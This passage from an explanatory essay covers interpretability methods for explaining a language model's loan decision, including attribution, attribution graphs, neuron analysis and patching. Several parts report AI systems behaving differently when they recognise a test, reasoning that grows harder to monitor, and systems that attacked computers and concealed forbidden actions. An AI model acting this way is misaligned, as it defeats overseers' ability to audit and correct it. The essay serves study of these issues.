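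In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask the more basic question of whether an explanation adds any information to the decision itself. Their test starts with every model the bank might be using that gives this applicant the same output, then removes those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if some pattern of outputs for other applicants was possible before the removal but not after it. More precisely, the probability of this must be above zero when the other applicants are a large enough random sample.

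SHAP fails this test if the bank might be using a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) of any depth. A deep enough tree can produce any decisions for any finite group of other applicants while this applicant's SHAP scores stay the same. The scores become informative if the tree has a known maximum depth. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but become informative if the gradient has a known maximum size and a limit on how quickly it can change. Where one applicant's explanation is uninformative, collecting explanations for any number of other applicants does not help.

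The result also applies to explanations such as "with a debt of $20,000, the model would have approved the loan". Unless the recipient knows that the model is fairly simple, they can't infer from this whether it would have approved the loan with a debt of $19,000. They could infer more if the bank showed that this was the smallest change of any kind that led to an approval, because every smaller change would then lead to a refusal. In practice, programs search for a small change that leads to an approval, without guaranteeing that it is the smallest.

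Günther and colleagues count only conclusions that are certain. Training is very unlikely to produce many of the mathematically possible models, and an explanation could make some of the rest much more probable without ruling any out. They leave this possibility to future research. They also leave language models to future research, since their results concern data in tables. They accept that attribution can be a useful heuristic for exploring data or finding bugs. For decisions with serious consequences, they suggest supplementing an explanation with information about how simple or stable the model is. For example, a bank could show that small changes in debt never cause large changes in its model's output.

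### Disagreement, manipulation and random weights

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had two explanations of the same loan denial that differed on whether a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

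The team then compared six methods on four datasets and eight kinds of model, using measures such as the share of the most important inputs that two explanations have in common. They found that the methods often disagreed. In an online study, they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

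A disagreement between two methods does not prove that either is wrong, as an example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows. Suppose a model sets a loan limit at the lower of $10,000, based on the applicant's income, and $30,000, based on the value of a house. With a baseline of zero for both amounts, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the income, which is what limits the loan. Shapley values divide the credit equally, because raising either amount alone from zero would have no effect. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

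For the same reason, agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that an explanation is right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that these methods agree more. A bank would then have fewer conflicting explanations to deal with, but the methods could all agree on scores that fail to predict what happens when the debt changes.

A model's developer can also deliberately make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, which often look different from real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) by building a system that made biased decisions about real people but switched to a harmless rule whenever it detected an artificial input. The explanations then mostly described the harmless rule. One of their tests used data on criminal defendants from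 COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. *SHLIME* (2025) reprints the charts from this test, which show how often each input variable ranked among the three most important.

A bank would have to set up this deception deliberately, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often attribution misleads honest users. The result matters more to a regulator, who cannot rely on scores a lender produces with its own system. Removing information from real applications would not fully solve the problem if the lender's system could recognise the edited versions.

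Another well-known experiment, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), tested whether explanations depend on what a model has learned. The team replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, which destroys what the classifier learned, and made new maps of the pixels' scores. Plain gradients produced clearly different maps, as they should. But guided backpropagation, a method that modifies the gradients to get cleaner pictures, produced maps that looked much the same as before. The maps still traced the outlines of the object, so they looked convincing even though the classifier no longer recognised anything. (Methods that examine a model's interior need a similar check.)

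These experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and did not involve today's large language models. They show that attribution can fail in these ways, but not how often it fails on a current model that reads loan applications.

### Why attribution is still useful

Attribution has found real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. High-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This evidence was enough to show, without tracing a circuit, that the classifier would do badly on posts from other sources.

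LIME also takes little compute. On a laptop, it took less than three seconds to explain a decision by a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered inputs. Explaining a decision by an image network took about ten minutes. Because LIME needs only the model's outputs, a bank can use it on a commercial model whose weights are secret, where most mechanistic methods are unavailable.

Users can also check scores by removing inputs. If LIME gives a high score to the sentence about the missed payment, the bank can delete that sentence and run the application again. If the probability of refusal fell from 80% to 40%, that would be direct evidence that the sentence mattered. The score helps the bank choose which changes to test, and the test provides the evidence. In the two-sign example, deleting either sign alone has no effect with Model B, but deleting both reverses the decision, so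 the bank should also test changes in combination.

Removal tests can also mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that blanking out pixels can create an unnatural image, and the output may then change only because the image is unlike the network's training data. They could not find an empirical test that separated this effect from a fault in the model or in the attribution method, so they relied on axioms instead.

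Even a perfectly accurate score describes the model, not the world. A high score for the missed payment doesn't show that missed payments lead people to default. To learn why borrowers default, a bank would need evidence about borrowers. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this limit holds even if the model predicts perfectly and the explanation is perfectly faithful, because a model can get the right results through a different process from the one that produces them in reality. They note that the same is true of circuit-based explanations.

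### Agreement and validity

Researchers at Guide Labs think these problems all arise because developers train models to make good predictions but not to support explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions that attribution scores must meet to be faithful and describes how to train a model that meets them.

They call the first condition agreement. The scores must predict what happens when someone changes the model's input or internal state. If Δ̂ is the change in the output's raw score that the attribution implies, and Δ is the change that actually occurs, then

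|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is an error that the user is willing to accept. Anyone who applies this condition has to state which changes the scores are supposed to predict. In the two-sign example, Shapley values of ½ each imply that removing one sign will lower the output by ½. The real fall is 1 in Model A and 0 in Model B, so the scores are off by ½ in both. They correctly predict that removing both signs lowers the output by 1.

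We could instead score each sign by the effect of removing it alone, which would give 1 and 1 in Model A and 0 and 0 in Model B. These scores correctly predict the effect of removing either sign, but their sums, 2 in Model A and 0 in Model B, wrongly predict the effect of removing both. No pair of additive scores can predict all three removals in either model, because the effect of removing one sign depends on whether the other is present.

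The other condition, validity, requires changes of a kind the model encountered in training. If a language model was trained only on complete text, its response to an application full of gaps may reflect the unfamiliar gaps rather than the importance of the missing words. A method can therefore predict the effect of a deletion exactly and still mislead people about what the deleted words contributed.

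Guide Labs's Steerling-8B meets the validity condition for missing words because of how it was trained. A program replaced a random share of the words or word fragments with a mask symbol, and the model learned to restore them. The share varied from none of the text to all of it, so an application with the debt masked is a familiar kind of input. But masking the debt tests what the model would do without that information, not what it would do if the applicant had paid the debt off. To test the second case, the bank should change the amount and run the model again.

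To get agreement for internal states, the developers added a layer near the end of the model that represents concepts, from a library of more than 33,000. Each concept makes a separate contribution to the raw score of each possible next word:

ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here ℓ(y) is the raw score of word y, φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the part of the score that the concepts do not account for. Because the contributions add up, removing one changes the score by that amount. Suppose that "refuse" leads "approve" by 1.39 (a probability of 80%) and that a concept for late payments contributes 0.9 to this lead. Removing that contribution reduces the lead to 0.49 and the probability to about 62%.

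This explains more than input attribution does, because it identifies an internal state that directly contributed to the answer. It does not explain how the model got from the words of the application to the concept, because the layers before the concept layer are an ordinary, opaque network. Madsen and colleagues say they aren't claiming that the whole model is understandable. They also require each concept's label to accurately describe what the concept represents. The concepts must also account for a stated share of the prediction, because otherwise the sum could be exact even if most of the decision came from ρ.

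The concept layer seems to reduce performance only modestly. It accounts for 4% of the model's weights, and Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The developers also found that the performance loss did not grow as they trained larger versions. Their approach works best when used from the start of training, and they expect weaker guarantees from adding it to an existing model. A bank that already uses another company's model would therefore have to persuade that company to train differently, or switch to a model like Steerling-8B.

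## Tracing one decision through a model's interior

A mechanistic account of a loan refusal has to name the internal states that led from the application to the word "refuse", so an auditor first has to decide what counts as a state. There are too many individual activations to list, and whole layers do too many things at once. Since 2023 most researchers have used features, which they extract by training a second network on the model's activations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used features to diagram the steps behind single outputs. Several groups have since argued that neurons were already a good enough unit, or that developers should train models whose circuits are easier to read.

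### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Neurons would be the most convenient unit because the model already contains them, but many respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Early attempts to describe the neurons of language models went badly, and Nick Cammarata recalls two of them in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). A project he started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. At Anthropic, a rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

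The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Suppose a model has two neurons but has to represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

high debt = (1, 0)

missed payment = (−0.5, 0.87)

short employment = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only "missed payment" is present, with a strength of 2, the two neurons hold the values −1 and 1.73. Multiplying these values by the matching entries of each concept's direction and adding the products gives 2 for "missed payment" and −1 for each of the other two concepts. A model that ignores negative results therefore recovers the right answer. But someone who looks only at the first neuron will see it rise with debt and fall with either of the other concepts, and may conclude that it has no particular meaning.

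The arrangement works less well when concepts occur together. If debt and a missed payment are both present at strength 2, the neurons hold 1 and 1.73, and each concept appears to have a strength of only 1. Superposition is therefore most useful for concepts that rarely occur together. This suits language models because many of the concepts they represent are irrelevant to any given sentence.

### Autoencoders and transcoders

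A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It converts an activation h into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the W's and b's to minimise

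‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises the use of many features at once, with λ setting the balance. The second term is needed because the autoencoder could otherwise copy every activation perfectly using features as mixed as the neurons. When it is included, the loss is lowest if the autoencoder finds patterns that recur in the data and uses a few at a time. Although the formula doesn't refer to meaning, researchers inspected the resulting features and found that many match concepts people recognise. Training again from a different random seed produces a partly different set.

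An autoencoder describes the features present at one layer, but an explanation of a decision also has to show how those features produced the ones at the next layer, through the MLP in between. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that an autoencoder's feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so tracing the feature through all of them can produce a circuit too large to use. Their solution is a transcoder, which is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. Each active transcoder feature adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the feature's strength, to the predicted output.

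Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the activation that the features at layer ℓ read and y_ℓ is the output of the MLP there, then

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises

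Σ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖wᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

where the first sum runs over the layers and the second over all features, wᵢ is everything that feature i writes, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a feature that is already strong costs little more if it gets stronger, and the penalty comes close to counting the active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.

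Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter circuits because each feature can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, produced a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter circuit is easier to read but may be less faithful to the original model. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. If the original model does this too, the shorter circuit does not show it.

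### How to build an attribution graph

For one prompt, an attribution graph shows which features influenced which others and the output. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder. In a small 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so easy cases do not inflate the figure. Even so, a replacement that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining the original's answers.

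They therefore build a local replacement model for the one prompt they want to explain. They run the original and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws from every other, and the divisors in its normalisation steps, which rescale the activations. They keep both fixed. At each layer and position they also add an error term, the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's imitation:

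e_ℓ = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ

The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The error terms would produce this match even with a very bad transcoder, so the match is no evidence that the transcoder is good. The two models can still respond differently when someone changes an internal state.

Because the attention patterns and divisors are fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The edge from a source s to a target t is

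A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the strength of the source and w(s→t) is the weight of its connection to the target. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature. It contributes 2. If other features contribute 0.7 and an error term contributes 0.3, the "Texas" feature receives 3 in total, two thirds of it from "Dallas". Error terms have no incoming edges, so a path that leads back to one of them stops there.

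Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, most of them unimportant. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and scale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If A is now the table of scaled edges and I is the identity matrix, the total influence of every node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is

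B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If "Dallas" supplies two thirds of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies half of the input to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", this path has a strength of one third. A program then removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

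Researchers next label and group the features by hand. To label a feature, they read passages that activate it and look at which words it promotes. Features near the input and output are usually easy to label because they respond to or promote particular words, while those in the middle take more work. Researchers then group features that play the same role. When the small model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to the word "Digital". Only the word's first letter mattered here, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough.

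The diagram readers see therefore depends partly on the analyst's choices. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately left out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that represent "this is a maths problem" when the model does a sum. They did not measure how much of the output the parts left in the diagrams could produce on their own.

Finally, they test the graph on the original model. They usually multiply the strength of a group of features by −1, keep the attention patterns fixed, and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They choose the range of layers where the change has the greatest effect, which makes a connection easier to confirm. These changes can also push the model into states it would never reach by itself, so a successful test is good evidence but not proof.

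### Replacing Texas

Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the Dallas prompt contains both the route through "Texas" and the memorised shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". But the graph describes an imitation of the model, and the model might rely on the shortcut alone.

The most informative test is to replace "Texas" with another place. Lindsey and colleagues collected features for other places from similar prompts, suppressed the "Texas" features and inserted the new ones. The model then answered "Sacramento" for California, "Atlanta" for Georgia, "Victoria" for British Columbia, "Beijing" for China and "Constantinople" for the Byzantine Empire. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce these answers. The later part of the circuit seems to take a place as input and return its capital.

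Places outside the United States sometimes required a stronger intervention than American states did. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into a circuit that normally handles states. An auditor could run the same kind of test on a loan refusal by taking the features for a small debt from a neighbour's application and inserting them into the applicant's. If the model then approved the loan without an unusually strong intervention, the debt features would be a credible part of the explanation.

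Addition allows a stricter test because an explanation can predict the exact answer. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for "ends in 6" while Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. This would make sense if the model added the final 9 to itself, giving a last digit of 8, and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

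They also compared the graphs' predictions with the original model's behaviour more broadly. The graphs' rankings of how strongly one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the rankings they got by removing features from the original model. When they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, the effects were similar one layer later but increasingly different after that. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single step, such as "Dallas" to "Texas", than for a long chain of steps, such as one through a loan application.

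### When a graph explains little

The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and even then the mechanisms they described were only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that the analysis takes a few hours of work per prompt, for prompts of only tens of words. A written loan application can easily be ten times as long, and a bank may receive thousands of them.

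Many of the failures come from fixing the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. Presumably it did so because the word followed "Aunt".

The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature for "B" was active, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. If a bank's prompt lists "(A) approve" and "(B) refuse", a graph of the model's answer could be just as unhelpful.

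In other cases the error terms hide the mechanism. Someone asked the model, in scrambled spelling and capitals, to write an office macro that searches for passwords, and it refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal. Transcoders imitate a model less well on text unlike their training data, which is often the text an investigator most wants to understand.

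A graph also shows only active features, although a decision may depend on a feature that something else has switched off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally active but that familiar names suppress. To find them, Ameisen and colleagues had to compare a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. An auditor would be more likely to notice such features by comparing a refused applicant with a similar applicant who got a loan than by studying the refusal alone.

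### Attention and automation

A trace can also account for attention instead of treating it as fixed. An attention head, which moves information between positions, scores each pair of positions by multiplying a query from one with a key from the other. If the query and key are both made up of features, the score splits into contributions from each pair of query and key features. In the "Aunt Sally" example, "the current word is Aunt" in the query might combine with "the previous word was Aunt" in the key. Researchers at Anthropic added such pairs to their graphs in July 2025.

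The LessWrong user nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, trained separate transcoders for the queries, keys, values and MLPs of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For head h, the score between positions t and s is

S(h, t, s) = q(h, t) · k(h, s) / 8

where q and k are sums of the active features' contributions. About 10 to 20 features are active for each token, so a score can involve 15 × 15 = 225 pairs, and this is for one head and two positions. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 heads. Ameisen and colleagues had warned of this growth in complexity, and of the further problem that several heads may share one task. The extension therefore fills a gap in the explanation at the cost of making it much longer.

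Other researchers have worked on reducing the labour. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws the graphs for popular open-weight models, with an interactive viewer on the website Neuronpedia. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a program that helps to interpret these graphs. Its developer had spent several days printing out activations and annotating them by hand. The program selects the important nodes of a graph, runs the model on related prompts and compares which prompts activate each feature. For example, a feature that responds to Dallas and Houston but not to Oakland probably has something to do with Texas.

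Some questions may not need a graph. The Jacobian lens, another tool from Anthropic, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers by averaging, over many positions, how a small change to an activation affects what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve it by sorting the activations into clusters, calculating a separate average for each and mostly discarding the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, the new version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. Such a tool might quickly reveal that the model represented "Texas" between the question and the answer, but an auditor would still need interventions to show that this representation affected the answer.

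Several groups that use attribution graphs reviewed the research together on Neuronpedia. They concluded that existing tools, though imperfect, are good enough to answer many important questions, and that the field should spend more of its effort using them.

### The return to neurons

Every graph of this kind describes a replacement for the model, and researchers spend much of their effort checking that the replacement is faithful. They could trace the model directly if its neurons were readable. In November 2025 Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported that circuits made of neurons can be about as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. The team also repeated the Dallas example and found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state.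 Changing their activity changed the model's answer.

Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, goes further and argues that the evidence for superposition was misread. *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, presented the best-known example, an image model that seemed to spread a car feature over several unrelated dog neurons. If the model were storing the car feature there, something later in the network should have recovered it, but Cammarata now reports that nothing does. Many of the unreadable neurons in that model were in its last layers, which had design problems. After corrections to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

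On this view, most neurons that seem to respond to several unrelated things first responded to one and then came to respond to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of inputs might think the list was arbitrary.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative values separately. Roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata cautions that these figures depend on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations are included. The gap between these results and the 1.7% figure from 2023 is so large that different thresholds and models, as well as better tools, probably all contributed.

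*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested related claims on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents experimented on single neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using such a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The paper acknowledges that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

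The 2.9% is an average over a lot of text, so it is only weak evidence about one loan refusal. Many weak activations could cancel out in most sentences and still change a close decision. An auditor who traced only the strong neurons would have to switch off the rest on that loan application and check that the model still refused.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached similar conclusions by examining neurons' effects as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", which is the Gospel author's name and the first word of the program's name, John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts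 at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these have a recognisable connection with the fact.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons with other tools in a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models' behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. These are good results for units that take no effort to extract, but they do not show that a chain of neurons can explain a whole decision.

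In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) accepts much of the evidence but questions its scope, noting that nobody outside the large laboratories can check whether the results hold for their unpublished designs. The user also recalls that researchers turned to mechanistic interpretability to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. Neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text may be harder to describe in those situations.

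OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026).

### Dividing the weights, or removing most of them

Features and neurons are both ways of dividing up activations. Another option is to divide up the weights, since these perform the computation. Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey proposed a method for this in 2025, which writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

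W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each part c responds to one direction in its input, v_c, and writes one direction to its output, u_c. The parts are trained so that, on any one input, most can be removed without changing the output. An explanation of a refusal would list the few parts that the model needed for this application. The parts add up to the original weights, so the explanation doesn't rely on a separate imitation of the model, which might work differently. Bushnaq and colleagues demonstrated the method on small artificial models where they knew what the right parts were. Those models are much simpler than one that reads loan applications.

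OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao instead trained new models in which almost all the weights are zero. Barez and colleagues class this approach, weight-sparse training, among the methods that make a model interpretable by design. Each neuron in these models has only a few connections, which leaves much less to trace. To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues remove as much of the model as they can while it still performs the task.

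One of their tasks was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model's first MLP uses one neuron to detect that a quotation mark is present and another to distinguish single from double. Much later in the model, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The model could still do the task when they deleted everything outside this circuit, but failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

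This is a far more complete explanation than any attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it concerns a much simpler decision by a much weaker model. Sparse models need far more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same ability. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. They had some early success linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, but the explanation then again depends on how well one model imitates the other.

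### Why Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed course

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now chooses practical safety problems and measures progress on tasks with clear results.

Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations from few features, but did not know how much accuracy was enough. They learned more from testing specific predictions, several of which failed. For instance, they expected a classifier built on a few autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than other classifiers, but it mostly did not.

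Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, partly because it was good at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. This simple technique did not require identifying a circuit, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses it to argue that researchers should try simple methods before complex ones.

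Nanda and colleagues do not rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with more time. But the interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". One reader of the announcement objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand neural networks, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

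Anthropic has given up its focus on complete explanations of models partly because it needs explanations of particular decisions sooner. One of Lindsey's reasons for this urgency is that people may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its situation drove the decision.

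## Whether the parts named caused the decision, and how much they cover

Showing that an internal part of a model caused a decision takes more than finding that part active, because a "missed payment" feature may be active whenever the input mentions a missed payment, whether or not it affects the answer. Researchers therefore change the part and measure what happens to the output. The result depends on what they replace it with and what they hold fixed, and two reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same part.

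### Removing a part and transplanting it

An internal part is necessary for a decision if the decision would have been different without it. It is sufficient if it can produce the decision without help from the parts under comparison. Ablation tests necessity. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a part S on an input x as

s(S, x) = M(x) − M(x with S set to h̃)

where h̃ is the replacement value and M measures the output. In the loan case, M could be the lead of "refuse" over "approve" in raw scores, which is 1.39 when the probability of refusal is 80%. Suppose that removing the "missed payment" feature lowers the lead to 0.60. The effect is 0.79, and the probability of refusal falls to about 65%. The feature supplied more than half of the lead, but the model would probably have refused without it. An auditor should report both facts.

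Patching can test sufficiency by moving the feature's value into another run. If a neighbour got a loan, the auditor can insert the applicant's "missed payment" value into the neighbour's run and calculate the share of the difference that it carries over:

R = [M(neighbour with S from applicant) − M(neighbour)] / [M(applicant) − M(neighbour)]

If the neighbour's lead is −1.61 and the transplant raises it to 0.59, R is 2.20 / 3.00, or 73%. The feature is then enough to turn the approval into a refusal, given everything else in the neighbour's run. A stricter test keeps only the named parts and replaces the rest of the model's activations. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating such tests on random sets of parts of the same size, because removing almost any part may do some damage.

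Researchers often patch a part of a model, see the output change and call that part the mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that this experiment doesn't show that the part was necessary or that no other part could have had the same effect. Saying the part was necessary is a claim about what would have happened on one particular input if the part had been different, and the claim is undefined until researchers specify what else stays fixed.

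### A fast estimate of patching

Patching takes a separate run of the model for every part or connection tested, which is expensive when there are millions of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, calculated for activations instead of inputs:

s ≈ (∂M/∂h) × (h_original − h_replacement)

When an activation has many entries, the estimate is the sum of the products. Computing it takes two forward runs, one on each input, and one backward run that gives every gradient.

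Because the estimate uses a single gradient, it can be zero for a part whose effect has levelled off, even if replacing that part would reverse the decision. A common fix, taken from integrated gradients, is to move from one input to the other in small steps and average the gradients.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that this average gives every step the same weight, however far the activation moves. They instead weight each step's gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 3, and stays at 1 in the second, where the gradient is 1. The ordinary average gives 2, and the weighted version gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that their scores rank parts in the same order as real patching when the output is a sum of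 separate contributions. The ordinary average lacks this guarantee. Real models are not such simple sums, so the guarantee may not hold for them. An auditor can use either score to choose which parts to test but should then patch those parts.

### Two parts that each suffice

Redundancy can hide causes inside a model, as it can among inputs. If one part causes refusals for high debt and another causes refusals for missed payments, removing either part alone won't change the decision for an applicant with both, but removing both parts would lead to an approval.

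*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the results of patching and ablation depend on generally unrelated quantities, so neither result limits the other without further assumptions. If several parts can each reverse an output, patching any one of them will reverse it, but removing any one has no effect. Someone who ran only the ablations would wrongly conclude that every part was dispensable.

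The opposite error occurs when the model refuses only applicants with both warning signs. Removing either part then reverses the refusal, but transplanting just one into the model's run on a similar applicant with neither sign does not change the decision.

Testing parts in combination can distinguish these cases, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 26 parts, there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million. Researchers can test only a sample of these and may miss the combination that matters.

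### Parts that take over

In some models, a part that normally contributes little does more when another part stops working. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found this while studying the best-known circuit in a language model, which they describe in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave the model, GPT-2 small, unfinished sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a shop and John then gives a drink to someone. The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification.

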